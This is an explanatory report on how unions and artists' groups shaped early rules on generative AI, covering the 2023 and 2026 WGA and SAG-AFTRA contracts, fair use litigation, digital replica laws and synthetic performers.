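# How creative workers' campaigns shaped the first rules on generative AI

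## Organized artists, generative AI and how influence can be judged

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Since 2022, writers, actors, musicians, book authors and illustrators have tried to control what companies do with it through strikes, contracts, lawsuits, open letters and lobbying. Some of the first binding rules on the technology came out of these disputes, though others often wanted those rules too.

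### What the technology takes and what it replaces

Artists have three separate grievances, and each calls for a different kind of rule.

One dispute concerns training, in which developers use a body of data to adjust a model's parameters. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a new model's parameters start as random numbers, and its output is meaningless. Developers run examples through the model, measure how well it does, and change the numbers slightly to improve the result. They repeat this until the model can handle new material. The examples include very large numbers of copyrighted works. AI companies argue that licensing so much material is impossible in practice. Artists answer that companies are using their life's work, against their will, to make products that compete with them.

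A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a particular person's voice or likeness, used to make it seem that the person performed. In April 2023 the song "Heart on My Sleeve" drew over fifteen million views on social media with vocals that sounded like the musicians Drake and The Weeknd. Neither had known about it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024). A studio can also use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that looks or sounds human but doesn't replicate any particular person.

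The best account of how individual workers experience the loss of paid tasks is *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 creative professionals. One freelance writer reported that people "order way less from me now." Almost all the interviewees thought AI could not yet replace their own work, but many worried about later versions. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of creative-industry executives expected the tools to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs, though this figure does not measure actual job losses.

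### Unions, associations and copyright owners

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents US film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors, voice actors, broadcasters and recording artists. As unions, both can bargain collectively, negotiating one contract that covers everyone they represent. For film and television, they negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the Hollywood studios and streamers.

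The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees this process, explains the rules in *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. An employer must meet the union at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other "mandatory subjects," but it does not have to agree to anything. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may put its last offer into effect. The law therefore requires employers to negotiate, but unions win concessions mostly through the threat of a strike. According to SAG-AFTRA's log of its AI work, the union declared digital replicas a mandatory subject in March 2023. On that view, companies had to bargain with the union before they could seek replica rights in an individual actor's contract.

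Strikes have limits too. According to the NLRB, it violates labor law to strike over issues unrelated to employment terms or to try to coerce neutral companies into a dispute. A union can stop work at a studio that employs its members, but not at an AI developer that trained a model on their films.

Book authors, illustrators and many composers mostly work freelance, which limits how they can bargain. The Authors Guild, an association of US writers, can sue, lobby and advise its members, but it cannot call a strike for better terms. The Guild's *Collective Bargaining* explains that freelancers count in law as independent businesses, which can face antitrust liability if they agree on minimum prices or organize a boycott. Employees are protected from this by the labor exemption. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, treats the exemption as settled for employees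 but acknowledges open questions about independent contractors. The Guild is campaigning to change the law and so has reason to stress the danger, but even an unsettled risk is enough to deter most associations. In April 2023 the Guild and eight other groups asked Congress for the right to negotiate collectively (Authors Guild, 2023).

They asked for it on the condition that creators would not become employees, because employees generally do not own the copyright in what they make. This trade-off between bargaining collectively and keeping copyright is central to the subject. A novelist who has kept the copyright can sue but negotiates alone, while a screenwriter can strike, but the studio usually owns the script and decides whether to license it or sue over it. The WGA faced this problem in December 2024, when, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it wrote to the heads of seven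 studios and streamers urging them to stop AI companies' theft of writers' work.

Studios, record labels and publishers are the main rights holders, meaning the owners of copyrights. They are sometimes the artists' allies and sometimes the employers artists bargain with, and they can be both at the same time. SAG-AFTRA's members were on strike against the studios from July to November 2023. That October, senators published a draft of the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA says it had drafted the bill with the trade associations of the record labels and the major studios.

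### Copyright, fair use and the right of publicity

Copyright gives the owner of a creative work control over who may copy, distribute or adapt it. Training a generative AI model raises a copyright question because developers copy works when they collect and prepare the data, and may make more copies during training itself.

AI developers' main defense in the United States is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide it case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The purpose factor includes whether the use is transformative, whether it is commercial and, as HHR Art Law (2025) notes in a summary of the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, whether the user had lawful access to the work. Under market effect, the Office considered lost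 sales, lost licensing fees and "market dilution," in which AI output crowds the market for human work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office's position was that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

Copyright does not protect a voice or face in itself. People instead rely on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Most states recognize some form of privacy or publicity right, by statute or court decision, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*, but the protection varies by state.

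### Consent, credit, compensation and transparency

Artists' campaigns usually sum up their demands as "consent, credit and compensation." They want companies to ask before using someone's work, acknowledge the person and pay them. Kyi and colleagues trace the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Creative workers took it up after generative AI appeared.

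Kyi and colleagues wanted to know whether the slogan matches what workers want. They held hour-long interviews by video with seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. Eight were freelancers and twelve worked for companies. The answers supported the slogan unevenly:

- Almost everyone wanted companies to ask for consent. The exceptions were employees who reasoned that their employer already owned the work.
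- Everyone wanted compensation. Many employees considered their salary sufficient while they held the job, but wanted more if the company went on using their work after they left.
- Credit divided them. Some thought themselves too little known for it to matter, some thought that the credit belonged to their employer, and some did not want their name attached to output that they could not control.

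The interviews also exposed a weakness in consent as a remedy, since a worker who needs the job may have no practical way to refuse. An engineer at a large company said that staff "can't really tell them they can't use our code." Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest that representatives could give or withhold consent for a whole workforce. Very few of the interviewees belonged to a union.

The sample is small, and the participants were young, with an average age of about 29. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and the freelancing platform Fiverr. A third were programmers, and none were actors or musicians. The study is good evidence of the range of reasons people give, but it only weakly indicates how common each view is among the artists who campaigned.

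Many interviewees made a fourth demand, for transparency. They wanted to know whether anyone was training a model on their work, and on what terms. The other demands depend on this one, since people can't refuse or charge for a use they don't know about. Organizations have also called for transparency. In April 2024, the WGA endorsed a federal bill that would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and in 2025 it supported a California bill with a similar aim.

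### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: SAG-AFTRA co-founds the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition with principles on AI.
- May 2023: WGA members go on strike.
- July 2023: SAG-AFTRA members go on strike.
- September 2023: The WGA and the studios agree on a contract with AI terms.
- October 2023: Senators publish the draft NO FAKES Act.
- November 2023: SAG-AFTRA and the studios settle, with terms on digital replicas.
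- March 2024: Tennessee's governor signs the ELVIS Act, a state law on AI copies of voices.
- July 31, 2024: The Copyright Office recommends a federal law on digital replicas in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024).
- September 2024: California's governor signs two laws on digital replicas, AB 2602 and AB 1836.
- May 2025: The Copyright Office releases its report on AI training.
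- June 2025: Federal judges rule on training and fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.
- April 24, 2026: WGA members approve a four-year contract, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.
- June 4, 2026: SAG-AFTRA members ratify a four-year contract of their own.
- June 18, 2026: The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advances the NO FAKES Act, according to McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*.
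- July 2026: The $1.5 billion settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic wins approval, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.
- September 29, 2026: A federal appeals court rejects a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which it stressed was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.
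- September 30, 2026: Senator Ted Cruz blocks a bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).
- October 2026: SAG-AFTRA members ratify new television animation contracts, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.
- October 29, 2026: Five entertainment unions, including the WGA's western branch and SAG-AFTRA, file a brief supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.
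- November 2026: The WGA's western branch responds to a European Union consultation on copyright and generative AI.

### Three tests of influence

When a rule follows a campaign, the campaign did not necessarily cause it. Legislators, judges and companies have their own reasons for acting, and organizations tend to claim credit for any outcome they wanted. Three questions help separate influence from coincidence.

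One test of influence is *timing*, or whether the artists' demand came before the rule. If a union took up an idea only after a bill contained it, the union did not originate it. This test is easy to apply but also easy to pass, so it is mostly useful for ruling out claims.

One test of influence is whether the wording of a rule, or the decision-maker's stated reason for the rule, includes what the artists demanded. A clause that repeats a union's proposal is much better evidence than a general statement of sympathy for creators. Stated reasons need some caution, because officials may cite artists as the more appealing beneficiaries of a rule that an industry wanted.

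One test of artists' influence is whether a rule would have come anyway because richer or stronger parties wanted it. The answer is always a judgment, based on who else lobbied, what they stood to gain and who opposed the measure. The case for artists' influence is strongest where a more powerful party resisted and then gave way.

The Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation of a federal law on digital replicas shows how the answers can differ. The timing fits the artists' claim of influence, since SAG-AFTRA had campaigned on voice and likeness from March 2023 and sent the Office comments that October. The wording supports the claim fairly well, because the Office wrote that "numerous commenters called for a new federal law" and gave their input as part of the basis for its conclusion. The claim is weaker when other explanations are considered. Studios and record labels had already helped to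 draft such a bill, and the Office was also concerned about robocalls that impersonated political candidates and about fake pornographic videos. The artists contributed to the recommendation, but the Office might well have made it without them. The same report also addressed their complaint that AI output imitates individual artists' styles. The Office called this concern serious but recommended no new protection for style.

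## The writers' strike and the AI terms in the writers' contract

The WGA's contract with the studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets minimum fees and working conditions for US film and television writers. The 2020 version expired on May 1, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the guild could bargain over generative AI almost as soon as the technology became widely known, and probably before the studios relied on it.

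### The opening proposals and the walkout

The guild raised AI at the opening bargaining session on March 20, 2023. *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* (Geisinger, 2023) reported that the guild's initial proposal allowed AI as long as it did not affect writers' credits or residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses their work after its first showing. Under the proposal, studios could not treat AI output as source material, meaning existing work, such as a novel, that a writer adapts. A writer who revised an AI-generated script would still count as its first writer, according to Gizmodo's *Writers Guild of America Considers Letting AI Write Hollywood Scripts*. That idea later became the core of the contract's AI terms.

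By May 1 the guild was also asking for limits on training. A status sheet from the WGA (2023) proposed that AI could not write or rewrite material covered by the contract or serve as source material, and that nobody could use covered material to train AI. The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. It gave its reasons three days later in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). It said that writers wanted to use AI without changing how credits worked, which was complicated because AI material could not be copyrighted, and that the companies wanted much more discussion first.

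Writers went on strike on May 2. The guild's sheet listed 15 unresolved issues, with AI last. Most of the others concerned pay, streaming residuals, and how many writers a show had to employ and for how long. The guild valued its proposals at $429 million a year and the AMPTP's offer at $86 million. The WGA (2023) later valued the final deal at $233 million. The AMPTP disputed the guild's estimates. It said the guild had valued the proposed increase in minimum pay at about $41 million a year, while pension and health plan data suggested about $97 million. Neither side gave a separate value for the AI terms.

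In August the WGA published the cost of its demands to each company in *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023). Disney would pay $72 million a year, or 0.088% of its revenue, and Netflix $65 million, or 0.206%. These percentages favor the guild's case because they use revenue instead of profit, and companies such as Amazon earn most of their revenue outside film and television. Still, the sums were small for companies of this size.

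### How AI grew during the strike

AI seemed a lesser demand at the start, but no issue resonated more during the strike, according to Fortune (2023). Even people on the picket line doubted at first that they would gain much on it. Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood Pen vs. Code* describes how the guild's leaders turned an unfamiliar subject into a story of man versus machine. The AMPTP helped them by publishing a list of studio responses that offered annual meetings, which one interviewee told LMU Newsroom was "incredibly offensive." The threat was also new to many writers. Danny Tolli, a television writer and co-executive producer, had not imagined before 2023 that AI might endanger his career, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024).

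Accounts like these are better evidence of what motivated the strikers than of how the negotiators spent their time. The AI article fills about three pages of the 94-page agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023). It was still hard to settle. The journalist Ryan Faughnder, quoted in Mind Matters (2023), placed AI among the last and most difficult points because neither side wanted language that would backfire within three years.

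A timeline from the AMPTP shows comprehensive offers on April 14, 26 and 30, and then none until August 11. By then the writers had been on strike for 102 days, and the actors were on strike too. The AMPTP (2023) published the August offer on August 22, shortly after the guild met with four chief executives. The offer contained most of the eventual AI terms. AI output would not reduce a writer's pay or credit, studios would disclose it, and no writer would have to use AI to write.

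The guild acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI, but objected that the companies still refused to regulate training. On September 8, the 130th day, the WGA (2023) complained that it had received only one offer since the strike began. The two sides reached a deal in late September, and the strike ended after 148 days. The New Republic's *Hollywood CEOs Thought They Could Wait Out a Writers’ Strike* concluded that the studios had misjudged their own strength.

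### The AI article, clause by clause

The WGA (2023) published the full agreement, which added an Article 72 on generative AI. It has seven clauses:

- Clause A defines generative AI, with ChatGPT and Midjourney among the examples, and excludes older technologies, such as those used in visual effects.
- Clause B establishes that AI is not a "writer," because it is not a person. Its output therefore cannot be "literary material," the contract's term for the stories, scripts and other writing it covers.
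- Clause C deals with a studio that gives a writer AI text as the basis for a script. The studio must disclose where the text came from, and cannot use it to reduce the writer's fee, credit or other rights.
- Clause D requires writers to get the company's consent before they use AI, and to follow its AI policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI might weaken its copyright in the script.
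- Clause E prevents a company from making a writer use AI to generate script material. It may still require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker.
- Clause F leaves the training question open. Each side reserves its rights, and the guild may argue that training on scripts infringes rights that some writers have kept.
- Clause G commits each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI and plans to use it.

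Clause C matters most in practice. Normally, a studio pays a writer less if it supplies an existing script, because the script is "assigned material." The earlier script can also affect the credits and may deprive the new writer of "separated rights," which go to the writers of original material and include payments for sequels. Under the clause, AI text has none of these effects. The AMPTP pointed out that this treats AI text less favorably than some human work: a script bought from a British writer outside the guild's contract would still count against the person who rewrote it.

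The rule applies only to AI text that nobody has published or exploited. A studio could otherwise publish an AI-generated story and then hire a writer to adapt it as source material, so the companies agreed not to evade the rule by publishing AI text. The clause also protects writers who use AI with the company's consent by treating the resulting script as their own literary material.

Under the final terms, a studio may generate as many scripts with AI as it likes, and Clause C gives worked examples of a studio doing so. Some outlets wrongly reported that the contract bans studios from using AI to write scripts. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* made the claim in its headline, and the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported that the guild had persuaded Hollywood not to produce or modify scripts with AI. The reported ban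 resembles what the guild asked for on May 1.

### What it costs to have a writer revise an AI script

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, then hires a writer to rewrite it. If a person had written the draft, the minimum fee for the rewrite would be $46,152, according to the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). For the AI draft, the studio must instead pay the $103,822 minimum for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because the writer has no assigned material. The AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) match both amounts to the provisions that Article 72 cites. The total of $126,899 is 2.75 times the rewrite fee.

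| Minimum fee, May 2026 to May 2027 | Film costing $5 million or more | Film costing less than $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of a human writer's screenplay | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Page-one rewrite of a human writer's screenplay | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Rewrite of an AI-generated screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |

The 2026 contract adds a category with a lower rate, the page-one rewrite, for jobs in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. A studio should not be able to use this rate for work on an AI draft, because it applies to an assigned screenplay and AI text does not count as assigned material.

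The studio therefore saves nothing on the writer's minimum fee by generating the draft. It might still save time or order fewer drafts from human writers, and Article 72 does not prevent either.

The effect on credit is similar. An AI draft gives nobody a claim to credit, whereas a person who had written the draft would have one, and the rewriter might have to share credit or receive none. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the script, that writer receives the ordinary rewrite minimum, and the first writer's version counts when credits are decided.

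Credit in turn determines residuals. For a theatrical film, the credited writers receive 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from television and most streaming, but nothing from the cinema release. If those receipts came to $10 million, a writer with sole credit would receive $120,000 in residuals, and an uncredited rewriter would receive none.

### Whether the strike produced the 2023 terms

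The AMPTP's response to the guild's proposals supports the guild's claim to have caused these rules. In March, the guild proposed that a person revising an AI script should count as the first writer, and the AMPTP offered this in August. The AMPTP also wrote in its August document that the companies "agree to the WGA's proposal" that writers should not have to use AI.

Other explanations are more convincing for some clauses than for others. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labor-relations consultancy LRI Online, argued that the AI terms were not necessarily a union achievement and protected studios as much as writers. This argument has some merit. The AMPTP had stated in May that the contract already limited the word "writer" to a person, so clause B may only have confirmed an existing rule. Clause D directly benefits the studios, because an AI-written script might not qualify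 for copyright.

The argument fails for the fee rule in clause C. The old definition of a writer did not settle what a studio owed someone who rewrote an AI draft. At 2026 rates the difference is $80,747 per script, and the studios had an obvious interest in keeping that money. They offered only meetings before the strike and accepted the rule 102 days into it. This is strong evidence that union pressure produced the fee rule, the disclosure duty and the ban on compulsory use.

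The writers' share of that pressure is harder to judge, since the actors were also on strike by August. The AI terms may also have been a fairly cheap concession. They cost a studio money only if it chose to work from AI drafts, whereas higher pay and minimum staffing would cost money on almost every production.

### The 2024 letter to the studios

Clause F let the guild argue its case on training, but the studios owned most of the scripts, so the guild needed them to act against AI companies. On December 11, 2024, the guild wrote to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, asking them to do so. The guild's magazine, Written By, also reported its call for the studios to "come off the sidelines."

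Six months later, Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney. Little besides the timing suggests that the guild influenced them. The studios were protecting their own valuable characters and would receive any damages or license fees. Their suit was also about images, not the writers' work that the guild had complained about. The letter may have added to the pressure on the studios, but they had enough reason to sue without it.

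### The 2026 contract

The guild and the AMPTP agreed on a new contract on April 4, 2026, almost a month before the old one expired and without a strike. It runs for four years and keeps all of the 2023 AI terms. The only addition, in the memorandum of agreement from the WGA (2026), is to clause G. A company must now notify the guild in writing when it licenses writers' work for AI training, but only if all of these conditions hold:

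- The license goes to a third party that is not affiliated with the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
- It covers literary material under the guild's contract.
- The purpose is to train a commercially available, public-facing system that creates new outputs.

This clause does not require a studio to give notice when it trains its own internal model on its scripts or licenses them to an affiliate. After receiving notice, the guild can request a confidential meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any." The clause does not ban training, with or without a license, and does not guarantee writers any payment.

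The WGA's descriptions of the terms are slightly more generous than the memorandum. A WGA summary extends the notice requirement to films and programs made from the scripts, though the memorandum mentions only literary material. On its AI page, updated in November 2026, the guild suggests that the notice will include any payment to writers, but the memorandum lists payment only as a possible subject of the meeting. The guild acknowledges in the summary that the memorandum prevails where the two differ.

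Even so, the notice is useful, because the guild can now learn of at least some deals and use the information in later negotiations.

The guild won so little on training partly because it had a more urgent problem, its health fund, which it described as a key focus of the talks. The industry had contracted, leaving fewer jobs and more writers relying on extended coverage between them, while the plan's in-network costs had risen 13% a year since 2019. The guild secured a projected $321 million in additional contributions over four years, $280 million of it new money from the companies. In return, members accepted higher premiums and out-of-pocket costs, and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. Most minimum fees rose by only 1.5% in the first year, compared with 5% in 2023.

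The contraction probably weakened the guild's bargaining position too. A strike threatens studios less when they are making fewer shows, and writers who have had little work are less able to give up more of it. According to the WGA (2026), members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, a total of 4,738, which is little more than half the number who voted on the 2023 contract. This is consistent with lower engagement, but members may also have not voted because they expected the contract to pass easily. The vote came after the deal, so low turnout cannot have affected the terms.

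These circumstances do not fully explain the result, because the AMPTP had also refused to limit training in 2023, when the guild was at its strongest. A concession on training is more valuable than one on fees or credit. A ban on training would restrict what studios could do with scripts they already own, and guaranteed payments would give writers a share of any licensing income. In 2026 the courts were still deciding when AI companies needed a license, so the studios had good reason to avoid committing themselves.

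## Performers' contracts on digital replicas and synthetic performers

The writers' AI terms deal with text. SAG-AFTRA's problem in its 2023 talks with the AMPTP was that a studio could scan an actor once and then use the copy in scenes the actor never performed.

### Background actors and the 118-day strike

The two sides argued in public about background actors, or extras. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan these actors, pay them for half a day, and then use the replica for any purpose, including AI training. In July 2023, the AMPTP called the union's account false. It said its proposal let a company use the replica only in the production that had hired the actor, and required consent and further payment for any other use.

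The final contract is close to what the AMPTP said it had offered. If that description was accurate, the basic rule on reuse was available before the strike. By the union's account, the strike won that rule and doubled the pay for a scan. A background actor who comes in only for scanning now earns a full day's pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

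SAG-AFTRA issued its strike order on July 13, 2023, and suspended it on November 9, after 118 days. The writers were also on strike for all but about the last six weeks of that time.

The signed agreement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), labels most items by the side that proposed them. The AI terms are labeled "Union Proposal No. 3," which shows that the union raised the subject, but not who wrote the final wording. The studios also had to give up a long-standing position. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that they have always been reluctant to accept contract language on technology with no established record of use, and that this led to the impasse over AI in 2023.

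### Replicas in the 2023 contract

The contract has separate rules for three kinds of digital replica:

| | Employment-based replica | Independently created replica | Background actor replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A performer takes part physically, for example in a scan, in connection with a job | A producer uses a replica of someone it has not hired for the production, often made from existing material | A background actor takes part physically, in connection with a job |
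| Pay for use in the production | The daily rate for each day the performer would have worked | Whatever the performer negotiates | No set payment, unless the replica plays a principal role |
| Residuals | Yes, if the same work in person would have earned them | Not required | Only for a principal role |
| Minimum for use in another production | The day performer rate | None | The background actor's daily rate |

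According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a replica first made for a particular film remains employment-based wherever it later appears, so a studio cannot avoid the stricter rules by relabeling an old scan.

Before scanning a performer, a producer must get their consent and give them 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if the job starts sooner. The producer also needs consent to use the replica, and this consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract.

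A studio may ask for consent at hiring to use a performer's digital replica in the same production. For any other production it must ask later, when the performer no longer risks losing the original job by refusing. One exception lets a studio get a principal performer's consent at the start for several productions, such as all three films in a trilogy, if it describes the use in each. That consent counts for a later film only if the performer also works on it or has died before production begins.

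A performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer never consented, the studio must ask whoever holds the performer's rights or, if it cannot identify or find that person, the union. Some members asked why the union should have this power. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* answers that the law gives the dead little protection in creative works such as films, even in states that recognize rights after death.

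Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day of filming at $2,000, then uses the actor's replica in scenes that would have taken four more days. The studio owes another $8,000 and must count the full $10,000 toward residuals, up to the usual caps. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, using "objective criteria."

An actor gets no extra pay if their existing fee would have covered the work, or if the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, the entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto gives the example of *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and his grandson. If one of them had been a replica acting beside the real Rogen, the studio would have owed him no extra pay.

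Background actors are protected less by payment than by limits on replacing them with digital replicas. The contract covers up to 25 background actors a day on a television production and 85 on a film, and a studio cannot use replicas to reach those numbers. It also cannot use an actor's replica to avoid hiring that actor. It has more freedom to fill out a larger crowd digitally. The contract also exempts "tiling," in which editors repeat footage of a small group to make it look like a big one.

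Other exceptions are broad:

- A studio needs no consent for a change that leaves the footage or sound "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded."
- It needs none for many kinds of post-production work, including changes to timing, pitch and cosmetics, and "an adjustment in dialogue."
- It may alter a principal performer's voice and lip movements for a foreign-language version without asking.
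- It may use an independently created replica without consent where the First Amendment protects the use, for example in parody or a biographical film.
- None of the replica rules apply to performance capture, in which an actor's movements and expressions drive a digital character.

If a studio breaks the rules, the union can take it to arbitration, but the arbitrator can only award money and cannot make the studio remove the replica from the film.

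### The 2023 rule on synthetic performers

Under the contract, a character counts as a synthetic performer only if no human voices it and the studio has hired nobody for the role. A studio that uses a synthetic performer in place of a union performer must notify the union and let it bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any."

The last two words allow the payment to be zero. The clause gave the union information and a meeting, but it did not give the union a veto or set an amount to be paid.

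A stricter rule applies when a studio puts a performer's name and facial feature into an AI prompt to produce a recognizable feature, for example to combine one actor's eyes with another's mouth. The studio must then bargain individually with each performer and get their consent. The rule does not cover a similar feature that the system produces without the performer's name in the prompt.

On training, the studios promised only to meet regularly and discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for using recorded performances to train systems that create synthetic performers.

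### Criticism inside the union

The law firm DLA Piper reported in *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023) that many members opposed the deal because of its AI terms. Justine Bateman, a former member of the union's national board, thought SAG-AFTRA should have blocked synthetic performers altogether. She urged members to vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore." The actor Matthew Modine also announced that he would vote against the deal, Bleeding Cool reported. DLA Piper pointed out that studios could still train AI on members' performances and require a scan as a condition of employment.

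The leadership replied that it had wanted guardrails and never a complete ban. It argued that labor law limits what a union can demand, and a ban could backfire because the union has no control over companies outside its contracts. On training, it noted that no other Hollywood guild had won a ban either, and the courts were still considering the question. It also argued that without the clause on synthetic performers, studios could have used them without notice.

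The union conceded more on compulsory scanning. Asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica, it wrote, "The short answer is yes." It said that producers had already done this less openly, and that performers would at least know before accepting a job. The critics were right that this is weak consent. Kyi and colleagues found the same problem among employees who felt unable to refuse their employer. The separate consent for later productions is stronger because the studio cannot make it a condition of the first job.

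Members also worried that "reasonably specific" would allow vague descriptions. The leadership was confident that an arbitrator would demand specific ones. Its claim that the exceptions to consent were "very limited" was less convincing, because the contract exempts whole categories of editing.

The national board approved the deal with 86% in favor. Members then ratified it with 78.33% in favor, on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Update*. The other 21.67% voted against it, although it ended a four-month strike and, by the negotiating committee's estimate, brought over a billion dollars in new wages and benefit funding.

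### Changes to the replica rules in 2026

Talks on the next contract began on February 9, 2026, and ended in a deal on May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Several of the new terms close gaps in the 2023 text. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes these changes:

- A replica that a studio makes from ordinary footage, without a scan, now counts as employment-based. The old definition required the performer's physical participation.
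- "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene. A studio can no longer rewrite the script afterward and describe the altered footage as matching it.
- Performers must receive at least the day performer rate for an independently created replica, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them.
- A studio needs consent before it uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027.
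- A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the transfer and the new owner accepts the contract's protections.

Under the 2023 terms, a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had already consented to that use. The union said in its 2024 guide that this would not weaken a strike, but it still negotiated a ban on such use in 2026. Without the ban, replicas could supply some of the labor that a strike withdraws. The ban applies only where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, so a studio can probably still make changes that fall under the exceptions.

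A producer must now have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. This may discourage routine scanning of everyone on set, but it is a low standard. Most producers could offer some reason, and they do not have to disclose it automatically when they hire the performer.

The actors got almost the same clause on AI training as the writers. It provides for notice of some paid licenses and a meeting on request, but it does not guarantee payment.

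### Tilly Norwood and the "significant additional value" test

Synthetic performers were mostly an abstract worry until 2025, when the British company Particle6 introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that it presents as an actress. The company's founder, Eline van der Velden, is a former actor. Her team made about 2,000 versions of the character, according to *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* (Cerrullo, 2026). Film workers objected that acting roles should go to people, and SAG-AFTRA said in September 2025 that it did not consider Norwood an actor.

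On its website *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 calls the character an "awareness project" and supports rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, Van der Velden says the character creates work and does not take actors' jobs. In July 2026 Particle6 announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. The film may well create jobs for the human directors, writers and editors the company plans to hire, but not for an actor in the lead role.

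By then the union had its new contract, which renames these characters "synthetics." In it, studios state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the production. They also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances."

The contract requires a synthetic performer to add "significant additional value" over both a live actor and a digital replica of one, but it does not define that phrase. An arbitrator might have to decide, for instance, whether saving money counts.

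Some of the most obvious justifications for using a synthetic performer fail because a studio could use a digital replica instead. A studio might argue that a scene is too dangerous for any performer, even a stunt performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the union would then ask why a replica could not do it. He sees "very little distinction" between what a replica and a synthetic performer can do, but a replica is based on a union member who must consent and be paid. A studio may have a better case for a synthetic performer if the character is itself artificial.

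A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain on a set schedule. If they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages. These may exceed what a human would have earned for the role, so using a synthetic performer could cost the studio more than hiring a person. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around filming dates and the availability of cast and crew.

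### The rejected "Tilly tax"

Before the talks, the union was expected to propose a simpler rule. For each synthetic performer, a production would pay a union fund what a member would have earned for the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly tax." It would have removed the saving on wages, which is one of the main reasons for using a synthetic.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the payment because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. That cannot be the only reason, because the studios accepted another rule on the same hypothetical use. The payment would have applied to every synthetic performer, regardless of the studio's reason for using one, whereas under the value test a studio with a strong case can hope to pay less or nothing.

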